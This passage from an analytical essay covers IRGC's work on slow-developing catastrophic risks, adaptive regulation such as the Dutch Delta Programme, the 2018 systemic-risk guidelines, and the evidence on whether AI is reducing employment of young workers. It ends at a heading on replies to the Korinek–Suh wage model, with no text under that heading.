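Dates and triggers do different jobs. A date makes people look again even if nobody has complained. American legislators use "sunset" dates, on which a law ends unless they renew it, for some tax breaks on wind and solar power. A trigger catches changes between dates, and some later proposals on AI and job loss rely on one. It has to come early enough to leave time for the work:

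trigger = limit − (yearly rate of change × years the response takes)

If a dike can cope with 60 cm of sea-level rise and would take 20 years to raise, work must start once the sea has risen 50 cm if it is rising 0.5 cm a year, but at 40 cm if it is rising 1 cm a year. At the faster rate, a trigger still set at 50 cm would leave only ten years for the work. The trigger therefore needs regular review.

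Rules that nobody revisits can also be too strict. At the London conference, Granger Morgan gave the example of cast metal parts. Regulators required extra metal in them because the quality of castings was uncertain, and the requirement remains even though engineers now understand casting well. Morgan feared that regulators would do the same to 3-D printed parts, which would lose many of the technology's benefits.

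### Revising after a disaster

The usual alternative is to leave a rule alone until something goes wrong. IRGC argues that such a rule becomes increasingly outdated until high costs or a crisis force an abrupt and painful overhaul. Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the conference that crises have sometimes led to good adaptive systems and sometimes to changes that were piecemeal or too late. One of his cautionary cases was NASA, which did not reform its institutions adequately after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

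Oye's examples of success, which include Dutch flood policy after 1953, Japanese policy after the Kobe earthquake of 1995, and the European programme to control mad cow disease, weaken a simple contrast between planning and crisis because they all began with a disaster. Oye also noted that regulators often need a clear event before the public will accept reform. A government that plans in advance must therefore act without the kind of event that has most often made reform possible.

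With a slow-developing catastrophic risk, the disaster that persuades everyone may be the regime shift itself, so the signal to act has to be a trigger set in advance.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has done this for floods, which threaten 55% of the country. In 1953 a North Sea storm broke through the dikes and killed 1,836 people. The government responded by building the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers that took more than forty years to finish. From the mid-1990s the law also required regular tests of the dikes. A second Delta Plan followed in 2014, and Pieter Bloemen, who worked for the government's Delta Commissioner, presented it in London.

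The first rule is a legal limit on the chance of flooding for each stretch of the main dikes. The limits in force since 2017 reflect a national aim that, by 2050, nobody behind these dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The regional water boards that maintain the dikes carried out a baseline assessment between 2017 and 2022. A large share of the dikes fell short of the new, generally stricter limits, and reinforcement is due to continue until 2050.

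The trigger is a "signal standard", a level at which preparations must start although the dike is still legally safe. For a typical stretch, the signal might be a flood chance of 1 in 3,000 a year and the legal limit 1 in 1,000. Suppose that wear, sinking land and rising water double the chance every 20 years. It then takes about 32 years to triple, which leaves ample time for a reinforcement that may take ten years. If the chance doubled every eight years, it would triple in under 13 years, and a dispute over land could delay the reinforcement until after the dike had reached the legal limit.

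A review every 12 years may change the standards themselves. Between reviews, officials monitor the climate, new research, the economy and what the public wants. They also try to keep later choices open, for example by keeping land beside a dike free of buildings so that they can widen the dike. The Delta Commissioner proposes a programme every year, and a dedicated fund of more than a billion euros a year pays for much of the work. Few other adaptive schemes set aside money to act on monitoring results.

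Bloemen said that the hardest part was telling signal from noise while watching for tipping points. The programme handled one such case reasonably well, when research on Antarctica suggested that the sea might rise faster than the plan assumed. The government began a special research programme in 2019 instead of waiting for the 12-year review. In July 2021 extreme rain caused hundreds of millions of euros of damage in the southern Netherlands. The worst flooding came from small tributaries outside the system of main dikes, so the programme's triggers could not have warned of it.

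The absence of a great flood since 1953 is weak evidence that the adaptive approach works. A dike with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failing has a 97% chance of going 30 years without a flood, and one ten times as likely to fail still has a 74% chance. The record does show that officials tested the dikes, published standards that many dikes failed, and are paying for repairs.

Bloemen warned against copying the programme too readily. The Dutch treat flooding as a technical matter and accept the chance of drowning as a measure of risk. Their country is also large enough to pay for the works, but still small enough that dry regions help wet ones. Most SDCRs lack these advantages, and few can be measured by anything as easy to define as the chance that a dike will fail.

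### When revision fails

Adaptive rules assume that a regulator can correct a mistake, and hysteresis may prevent that. Suppose the ball in its valley again follows dx/dt = h + x − x³ and settles within weeks of any change. A rule allows the outside condition h to rise from 0 by 0.03 a year, and a regulator reviews the rule every five years. At the first review the ball has moved from −1 to −0.91, and at the second, with h at 0.3, to −0.79. Both changes look mild. The valley disappears when h reaches about 0.385, near the end of the 13th year, and by the third review the ball is at 1.18. The regulator reviewed the rule on schedule but failed to prevent the shift, because the reviews measured the ball's position and ignored its distance from the hilltop.

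Some medicines are harder to withdraw than others. Under adaptive licensing, which the European Medicines Agency was then testing, a regulator first approves a drug for the patients who need it most, collects data on them, and widens or changes the licence later. Hans-Georg Eichler of the agency pointed out that regulators can generally recall ordinary medicines but may not be able to recall newer treatments, such as those that alter genes. Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, are harder still to recall. Their first release has to be small and contained, because a later review could do little to reverse a wider one.

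Even when a drug can be recalled, the regulator has to use its authority to do so. Eichler said that if a company does not deliver the studies it promised after approval, withdrawing the product is difficult or impossible. An American case suggests that it is difficult but possible. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

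Someone without a stake in the outcome also has to review the evidence. Companies often hold the best data and have reasons not to share it, and a regulator may not want to learn that its rule was wrong. For American air-quality standards, an outside committee of scientists checks the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of the research, but the head of the agency can change the committee. In 2018 one administrator disbanded an expert panel that advised the committee on fine particles, and in 2021 his successor dismissed the whole committee.

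These standards are among the best-known cases of planned adaptation, and their record is mixed. The law requires a review every five years. The agency limited the yearly average of fine particles to 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, kept that limit in 2006, cut it to 12 in 2012, kept that in 2020 and cut it to 9 in 2024. Only the last of these reviews met the five-year deadline, though the agency did lower the limit in line with the evidence. In 2025, under a new president, the agency asked a court to strike down the latest cut.

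Planned regulation worked less well for cars. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets up to 2025 and scheduled a review halfway. John Graham of Indiana University told the London conference that cheap oil had weakened the case for the targets, which were partly meant to protect drivers from rising fuel prices, and that the review might be politically difficult. In January 2017, a week before a new president took office, the agency finished the review early and kept the standards. In 2020 the new administration cut the required yearly improvement from about 5% to 1.5%, and in 2021 the next one tightened the rules again. These revisions followed elections more closely than new evidence.

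Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND found a less obvious failure in American water-quality policy, where the process of setting standards is adaptive but the standards themselves are hard to change. According to Lempert, plans labelled "adaptive" are rarely adaptive in more than name.

Revising rules also imposes costs on those who must follow them. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and earns 15 a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, those earnings are worth about 116 today, so the plant is worth building. If there is an even chance that a review will close the plant after five years, the expected value of its earnings falls to about 90, and it is no longer worth building. The regulator can promise to exempt existing plants, but then the old risk continues for as long as they run.

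Oye added that companies expect revisions only to tighten rules, and that established firms have often done well under the current rules and prefer to keep them. Regulators defend standards that they fought hard to win and fear that admitting uncertainty will encourage calls for deregulation.

IRGC answers that some instability is inescapable, because the science and the economy change anyway, and that investors can plan around a scheduled review better than a sudden overhaul. This holds only if the regulator keeps to the schedule and decides on the stated evidence, which did not happen with the American car rules. A slow-developing catastrophic risk worsens the conflict, since a hidden threshold calls for frequent reviews while investors want rare ones. A published trigger can reduce the conflict, because companies can follow the same measurements as the regulator and see a change coming.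 This requires both sides to trust the measurements and have a reasonable idea of where the threshold lies.

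## The 2018 systemic-risk guidelines and the Council's closure in 2023

By 2017 the Council had a definition of slow-developing catastrophic risks (SDCRs), a review of how to manage them and a scheme for rules that adapt, but no single procedure that a ministry or company could follow. It held two workshops in Potsdam that year, in March and October, according to IRGC's project page, and more than 40 experts contributed. The resulting 2018 *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* drew on the Council's work on SDCRs, emerging risks and resilience, as well as the 2005 framework.

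### From slow risks to systemic ones

IRGC adopts a definition of systemic risk as the threat that individual failures, accidents or disruptions pose to a system "through the process of contagion". When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the firms that had dealt with it lost money first, and then falling share prices and a shortage of cash hurt others with no direct link to it. IRGC uses the 2008 crisis as an example, although it left purely financial risks out of the project because scientists and regulators were already studying them.

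Under this definition, it no longer matters how fast a risk develops, so pandemics and cyberattacks count. Managers do not have to show that the danger is hidden or that the system has a second stable state. This was more practical, because most organisations can list the suppliers and networks they depend on, but few can find a hidden threshold.

A simple model shows how slow change still fits in. Suppose that each failed part of a large system brings down R others on average. One initial failure then leads to a total, itself included, of

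1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, a single failure may spread through the whole system. Companies that cut their spare stock a little each year to save money may push R up slowly, even though the initial failures are no more frequent than before.

However, the new definition fits some of the old cases badly. IRGC lists the Aral Sea as a systemic risk, although the sea shrank because of steady overuse, not a spreading failure. An assessor looking for ways failures spread could overlook this kind of damage. IRGC also writes that the sea could not recover even after the cause had gone, but the irrigation never stopped, and the northern part partly recovered.

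IRGC's earlier work also examined why institutions fail to act on dangers that experts can see. The guidelines list the four reasons for neglect, but their procedure largely depends on an organisation already wanting to act. IRGC names strong leadership and a willingness to look beyond the short term as conditions for success.

### The seven steps

In an invented example of the procedure, a water company supplies a coastal town from wells. Heavy pumping can draw seawater into the rock, and a salty well may take decades to recover.

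The company first explores the system it belongs to and decides where to draw the system's boundary. IRGC points out that any such boundary is artificial and affects which risks people notice. If the company draws it around its own wells, it will miss the farmers who pump from the same rock.

Next it writes scenarios, which are descriptions of how things might develop, without probabilities. They should include unlikely events that could end the whole operation, such as a long drought combined with a power failure. IRGC compares this to stress tests of how a large bank would cope with a crisis. The company's board then sets short-term and long-term goals and decides how much risk to accept.

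In the fourth step, the company develops strategies with the farmers and the town because it cannot protect the wells alone. It then looks for obstacles the plan missed, such as farmers who withhold their pumping figures or a regulator who is too close to the people he regulates.

The sixth step is to decide, test and carry out a strategy. IRGC recommends a robust one, meaning one that stays good enough in several possible futures. Suppose these are the costs, in millions:

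| Option | Wet future | Dry future |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Build a desalination plant | 40 | 40 |
| Agree with the farmers to pump less | 15 | 45 |

The agreement is not the cheapest option in either future, but it never costs more than 15 above the cheapest. Doing nothing could cost 60 more than the cheapest option, and the plant 40 more. The company can choose the agreement without knowing how likely a dry future is. It might first try the agreement with a few farms, much as Massachusetts ran its own health-insurance exchange before national law created similar ones across the United States.

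In the last step the company monitors the results and revises the strategy, along the lines of planned adaptive regulation.

The order of the steps is flexible, and in a crisis an organisation may start at the fifth. The guidelines are inconsistent about which steps it may then skip, with one passage allowing it to skip the first three and another the first four. This matters because the strategies come from the fourth step, and an organisation without any would have nothing to adjust.

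A more serious weakness is that the procedure starts from the organisation's own interests. IRGC wants outside parties involved at most stages, but the board sets the goals, and the guidelines do not prescribe a best objective. A Soviet irrigation ministry could have followed all seven steps and still decided to secure more river water for cotton.

### The navigator

IRGC wants one person, whom it calls the process manager or "navigator", to coordinate all this. A ship's navigator knows the ship's position and warns of hazards, but the captain is in command. In an organisation, the navigator brings in outside experts, puts scientific findings into usable language, gets departments to share what they know and makes clear who is responsible for which risk.

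The two titles differ slightly, in that a process manager applies existing procedures while a navigator builds new abilities during a transition. A large organisation may need both, and a small one can give both jobs to the same person. IRGC gives the example of a newly elected American president, whose transition team prepares for government before he takes office and whose other staff manage his policies afterwards.

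The navigator does not decide how to balance short-term and long-term goals. IRGC admits that an organisation may therefore underinvest in preparing for distant threats, perhaps because its leaders assume the trouble will come after they have left. The role helps an organisation that lacks information, but it gives nobody the power to force a decision. A navigator's advice may be set aside, as the commission set aside the scientists' advice on the Barents Sea capelin.

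### Three strategies

IRGC offers three broad strategies for the fourth step. An organisation can combine them or use them one after another as a regime shift seems to come closer.

One strategy is to strengthen a system's ability to organise and control itself. IRGC takes this from Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems and advises working with a system's own tendencies. Its example is the American retailer Walmart, which let store managers act without their superiors' approval after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. One manager who could not reach his superiors drove a bulldozer through his ruined store to salvage undamaged goods for residents. The company shipped 2,500 truckloads in three weeks and got food and water to the worst-hit areas much faster than the federal emergency agency.

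But Walmart had also prepared, with a permanent emergency unit of six to ten people that had grown to 50 two days before the storm arrived. And its staff and the residents wanted the same thing, whereas ten fleets left to organise themselves on a shared fishing ground may overfish it. IRGC accepts that a system's spontaneous order may not be the one that managers want.

Proactive intervention, the next strategy, takes four forms. Prevention makes a regime shift less likely, for example through flood defences, although higher dikes can encourage people to build behind them. Mitigation reduces a known cause of the shift. Adaptation keeps society working in the new regime, and IRGC considers it the best response if prevention is impossible or too expensive, or if the old and new regimes are similar. Transformation deliberately moves a system into a better regime, as Germany is trying to do with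 its energy supply.

IRGC believes that mitigation is rarely suitable for complex systemic risks, because so many causes interact. Yet in the same document it praises the Montreal Protocol, which worked mainly by phasing out a known cause. A systemic risk sometimes has a simple cause even when its effects are complex, so an organisation should check for one before turning to adaptation.

The guidelines also borrow the American systems scientist Donella Meadows's list of twelve places to intervene in a system. Taxes and standards are the easiest to change but have the least effect. Changing the goals of the system has much more effect, but people resist it more strongly. On the Aral Sea, a small charge for water would have been the easier, weaker kind of intervention, while giving up the cotton targets would have changed the system's goals.

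The remaining strategy is to prepare for crises with emergency and recovery plans, which can help whatever the cause of the shock. IRGC is too generous when it writes that the plans made for infrastructure after Katrina were "fully effective" when Hurricanes Harvey and Irma struck in 2017. Harvey flooded large parts of Houston, and Irma cut off power to about two-thirds of Florida's electricity customers.

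### What the method produced for Samoa

The guidelines include a worked example from Samoa, a South Pacific island group that faces rising seas. David Bresch of ETH Zurich and the Swiss weather service wrote it using Economics of Climate Adaptation, a method he and others had been developing since 2009, instead of the seven steps. The method covers roughly the same ground as the first four steps, so the example gives some idea of what they might produce.

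The method starts with the expected loss, meaning the average yearly damage over all the storms that might occur.

| Source of loss | Million US dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Risk today | 25 |
| Added by economic growth by 2030 | 22 |
| Added by climate change by 2030 | 30 |
| Total in 2030 | 77 |

The text of the guidelines gives the total as 77 billion, which must be an error, since the parts add up to 77 million. The figure for climate change comes from a high-impact scenario. Growth accounts for over two-fifths of the increase, because a richer country has more to lose. Samoa has little influence over the sea level but considerable influence over where people build.

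The researchers then collected possible measures from local people and others, including mangroves, reef restoration, sandbags, sea walls and moving buildings inland. They compared each measure's cost with the damage it would avert. The measures that pay for themselves would avert about 44% of the expected loss, or 34 million dollars a year.

They also considered a storm surge with a 1 in 250 chance of occurring in any year, or about 11% over 30 years. It would cost Samoa 34% of its yearly economic output. The cost-effective measures reduce this by 18 percentage points, and the researchers assumed that the country could bear a loss of 5%, which leaves 11% of output to cover. Insurance could cover all of this remainder for 7 million dollars a year, while further physical measures would cover only 49% of it for 23 million a year.

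The comparison makes insurance look better than it is. Insurance pays for rebuilding, but it does not keep the water out or save lives, and insurers can raise their prices as the sea rises. Still, the study was useful because it corrected a widespread belief in Samoa that people could do little about such a storm.

The example also conflicts with the guidelines' introduction, where IRGC argues that traditional probabilistic risk assessment does not work for complex adaptive systems. The Samoan study depends on probabilistic models throughout. These models suit storm damage because researchers can estimate how often each size of storm occurs. Rising seas can also make groundwater salty, which is much closer to an SDCR because the damage may be gradual and then hard to reverse. The published figures cover storm surge and give no separate result for groundwater.

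### The Council's work on AI

The Council came close to discussing AI and work in March 2013, when it and the Tällberg Foundation of Stockholm invited 40 people to Lausanne to discuss "the questions we aren't asking" and "the risks we aren't seeing". According to IRGC's annual report for that year, the topics included the consequences of digitalisation for businesses, governments and labour markets. The separate Rüschlikon workshop on SDCRs took place three months later.

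Self-driving cars received more attention. The Council discussed them at its London conference in January 2016 and again in Zurich that June. Morgan and colleagues quote the London report's suggestion that regulators might allow such cars when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers, or arguably even slightly before that, because the cars improve with experience. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year, while the cars would kill 110 in their first year and improve by 20% each year. Over five years the cars would kill about 370 people instead of 500. If they improved by only 3% a year, they would kill about 518, so allowing them that early would have been a mistake.

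This kind of learning works because people notice a crash at once and can count the dead. With an SDCR, they get no such feedback until late in its development.

The Council published a workshop report called *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* in 2018 and a policy brief on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) in 2019. A single biased decision or fake video can do harm, and that harm can be explained without the idea of a slow approach to a threshold. The idea might apply to one possible effect of deepfakes, in which people could gradually lose trust in all recordings, including genuine ones, and that trust might be hard to restore.

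The Council does not seem to have applied the SDCR idea to AI. Morgan and colleagues' list of its publications has only Nursimulu's report under slow-developing catastrophic risks, and has the work on algorithms and deepfakes under digitalisation.

The 2018 guidelines come closest in a passage on cars and taxis. IRGC warned that automated driving, electric cars and services such as Uber would together disrupt the taxi trade, and that many taxi companies had already lost business because they did not adjust. It suggested that taxi drivers might recover by adopting the same innovations. That is plausible for Uber, since a taxi driver can also use an app to find customers, but much less plausible for full automation, which removes the need for a driver.

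### Why the Council closed

When EPFL took over as main funder, it at first committed money only to the end of 2016. The Council was now a think tank within a university, working for an international audience. According to Morgan and colleagues, this combination made it hard to find additional money in its later years. They do not explain why, but a university's research funders may not want to pay for policy advice, and a national government may prefer to fund work on its own problems.

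The Council considered merging with other Swiss bodies but decided to close. Its remaining money and its publications went to the Laboratory for Energy Systems Analysis at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal research centre, which is using some of the money to study risks in the energy transition. EPFL and ETH Zurich have since closed their own risk centres. In October 2024 the laboratory hosted a meeting near Zurich where former participants, including those who wrote the 2025 retrospective, looked back on the Council's work.

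Morgan and colleagues also mention two difficulties that had little to do with money. The Council was seldom invited to advise at the national level, where governments write many of their rules. Some people also saw the Council as slowing innovation, particularly in AI, where some technical experts felt that regulation was holding back progress.

### Evidence of influence

Morgan and colleagues concede that the Council's influence has been difficult to measure beyond anecdotes. They report that citations of its framework and guidelines stayed high and that many professional guidelines cite the framework. Researchers in China have applied it to pollution, food safety and bullying in schools and universities. A former director at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, called the Council "the scout before the caravan", meaning that it showed policymakers the way.

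Their strongest example is Liu Yanhua, who sat on the Council's board while he was China's vice-minister of science and technology. He later chaired the country's Climate Change Expert Committee and used the Council's approach to examine climate risks. His case shows that the Council's ideas reached someone influential, but not that they changed China's climate policy.

They also write that the Council's earlier work provided foundations and practical guidance for building resilience during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they name no government that used the 2018 guidelines. Resilience was a common idea by then, and officials could have found it in many other places.

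None of this evidence concerns SDCRs. Morgan and colleagues describe six of the Council's projects at length, but not its work on SDCRs. They had good reason to include a success, so the SDCR concept probably had little direct effect on policy.

### Later work on linked catastrophes

Other researchers have continued to work on the broader problem. According to Morgan and colleagues, an international network called the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment is building on the Council's work to develop its own framework. In 2023 the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations worldwide, published a study of hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes. Like the Council in 2010, they considered what drives such hazards as well as the hazards themselves.

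Fisher and Sandberg's 2022 paper on governing global catastrophes applies the Council's account of complex networks to the whole world. At that scale, this creates a problem for the 2018 guidelines, which let each organisation start from its own position. A thousand companies could each reduce their own exposure and leave the links between them as dangerous as before.

In 2025 Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues published *Systemic Contributions to Global Catastrophic Risk*, which connects two bodies of research that had developed largely separately, one on how risks arise in an interconnected world and the other on the worst possible outcomes, including human extinction. They argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and weaknesses that the global system itself produces.

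The Council's guidelines deal partly with external shocks. A pandemic or a financial crash is an external shock to a single company, but often not to the world as a whole, because trade, travel and lending help create the danger. If Arnscheidt and colleagues are right, preparing each organisation for shocks leaves much of the problem unsolved, since somebody also has to address the causes. Their framework is conceptual, however, so how much is a matter of judgement.

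## Job loss from AI tested against the framework, 2022 to 2026

IRGC's remarks on taxi drivers raise the wider question of whether job loss from AI is a slow-developing catastrophic risk (SDCR). Since ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot built on a large language model, came out in November 2022, economists have argued over whether such systems are already putting people out of work. Each part of the SDCR definition is open to question in this case: whether the risk grows unnoticed, whether it leads to a critical transition, and even whether it develops slowly.

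### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks, and divided them into five groups.

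Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

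This is far from mass unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations at the start. The shortfall is therefore at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and held steady or rose where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The data on how people use AI come from a sample of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. AI could plausibly produce this pattern, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, and report several findings that weaken a causal reading.

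The gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI (the top and bottom fifths) is 18 percentage points, but it halves to 9 after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

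Timing is another difficulty. During the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed occupations, gaining about 13 points by the middle of 2020. It has since lost about 30 points. About 13 of those reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took relative employment below its old level.

The firms in the ADP payroll records are also larger than average. The gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was 13 points in those records, compared with about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey.

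Government records give the payroll results some support. In *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker linked employers' records to those of their workers and found that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed industries and states. Their employment there was down 12% after ten quarters. The speed of the fall makes AI a less likely cause. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that as late as September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Few firms would have stopped hiring within months of ChatGPT's release because they expected AI to do the work later.

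Results from other countries are just as mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that researchers have found a decline among young workers in Sweden, but that in Germany the link is statistically insignificant after accounting for remote work and the recession. In 110 economies, job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but no more clearly for junior posts than for senior ones.

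### Remote work and interest rates

The strongest rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured how exposed each job was to AI and how easily people could do it from home.

When each measure is tested separately, jobs two standard deviations higher on it had a junior share of new hires about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler put both into one equation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners because they learn a great deal from the people sitting next to them. The timing also fits, since junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before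 ChatGPT, as the economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

AI exposure and remote work are hard to separate as explanations because they mostly apply to the same jobs. A statistical comparison depends on exceptions, such as lawyers and family therapists, who can work from home but have fairly low AI exposure, and bank tellers and receptionists, who have high exposure but must be present. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations, both among jobs that can be done from home and among those that can't. They also repeated the Lambert and Schindler analysis as closely as they could on payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They conclude that the disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles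 and job advertisements.

Deming suggests that both sides may be partly right, because remote work broke junior jobs into separate written tasks that were later easier to automate. If so, the decline can't be cleanly divided between the factors. IRGC's 2010 work on emerging risks likewise treated causes as combining to produce an outcome.

Interest rates are a weaker alternative explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the "canaries" diagnosis is flawed. Frank and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations was already rising in early 2022. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

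In the most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment using the monthly US household survey for June to August 2026. They reasoned that this might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects on new graduates to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

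This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. If young people who would once have become junior programmers found work in less exposed occupations, employment would shift between occupations with little change in unemployment. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 1.9%. However, the household survey is small enough that noise could hide an effect on a narrow group.

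In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum described an analysis of more than 21,000 American firms. Those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level headcount by 12% in the two years after adopting it. Growing firms have more money for both software and staff, so AI may not have created these jobs, but the result shows that firms can use AI heavily without cutting junior staff.

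It is fairly well established that young people's share of jobs has declined in American occupations exposed to AI. It is less clear how much of the decline AI caused, and a reasonable reader could attribute anywhere from almost none to most of it to AI.

### Is the growth hard to discern?

The decline is hard to see partly because it consists of people who were never hired. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that fewer young people moved from not working into exposed occupations, while those already in them were no more likely to leave. Someone who never became a paralegal is not counted as an unemployed paralegal. Unlike a factory closure, reduced hiring has no date or list of the people affected.

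A cut in entry to a profession reduces its total employment slowly. Suppose that 100 people enter a profession every year and each stays for 40 years, so that it has 4,000 members. If firms cut entry by 19%, to 81 a year, the profession will have 3,924 members after four years, a fall of 1.9% that is easy to mistake for an ordinary downturn. If entry never recovers, membership will take 40 years to fall to 3,240.

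*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

Job loss from AI fits the first half of "hardly discernible at first or by non-experts" better than the second, because the experts cannot agree either. But almost everyone knows about the danger. The three economists NPR interviewed disagreed about the present, yet all saw a major shift in employment under way and had signed an open letter about it with technology executives. AIDS, by contrast, spread for years before doctors knew to look for it. People are already looking hard for job loss from AI, but they cannot measure its size, and it may be small.

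### Is it slow?

The speed of adoption is hard to measure. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in late 2029.

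Later figures are not comparable with the 3.7% of 2023, because in November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated averages on the wider question and found that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Among firms with fewer than five employees, it was 23.3%. On 19 October the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It is uncertain whether the new wording will affect the answers.

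Firms also use AI less intensively than these figures suggest. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025) describes research from Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution that compared how quickly the mix of occupations changed after the arrival of computers, the internet and ChatGPT. After 33 months, the changes were similar in all three cases.

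A gap of 19% within four years is fast compared with asbestos and slow compared with the collapse of a bank, but it is more useful to compare it with the time a response takes. By Nursimulu's calculation, a government needs six years' warning if it takes two years to agree on new courses and the first students take four years to finish them. A student who chose a computing degree in the autumn of 2022 graduated in 2026 into a job market that had changed while she was studying.

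The visible effects of AI on jobs have been slow so far, but the rest may not arrive at the same pace. In a technology's first years, the pace of adoption tends to limit its effect on jobs, and adoption can speed up. A ministry that expected the risk to develop over decades, as the shrinking of the Aral Sea did, could respond much too late.

### A model in which wages rise and then collapse

The argument for a threshold comes from theory; none of this evidence concerns one. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as tasks that differ in complexity. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, then more complex ones. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines being able to do every task that people can.

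A simple version shows how this works. Let β be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of machines and L the number of workers. Machines spread themselves over the automated tasks and people over the rest. The tasks complement each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so doing a great deal of one does not make up for neglecting another. With a particular choice of how strongly they do so (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output is

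Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

The wage is what one extra worker adds to output:

w = Y² × (1 − β)² / L²

These formulas hold until machines are spread so thinly over the automated tasks that it is worth employing people on those tasks too. After that point a worker earns the same as a machine, which is 1 in this example. The table shows the wage for a small and a large stock of machines, with L set at 1.

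| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, K = 9 | Wage, K = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30.3 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 18.5 |
| 99% or more | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages at first because machines make the automated goods plentiful while labor for the remaining tasks is scarce. Wages fall once so few tasks remain that there are more than enough people to do them. More machines make wages peak higher and later, so the model describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough and there is always more complex work to move on to, but they collapse if machines can do every task, and the fall can begin well before that.

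With 99 machines, the wage drops from 30 to 1 as the share of automated tasks rises from 90% to 99%. Anyone who judged the danger by wages would have been most reassured just before the fall. Renn's objection to learning by trial and error applies here.

But the model has no tipping point in the Council's sense, because each combination of machines, people and automated tasks gives only one wage. If the share of automated tasks fell back to 90%, the wage would return to 30, so there is no hysteresis. As with the water of the Aral Sea, the outcome follows its cause in both directions, although it changes much more steeply here.

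### Replies to the model

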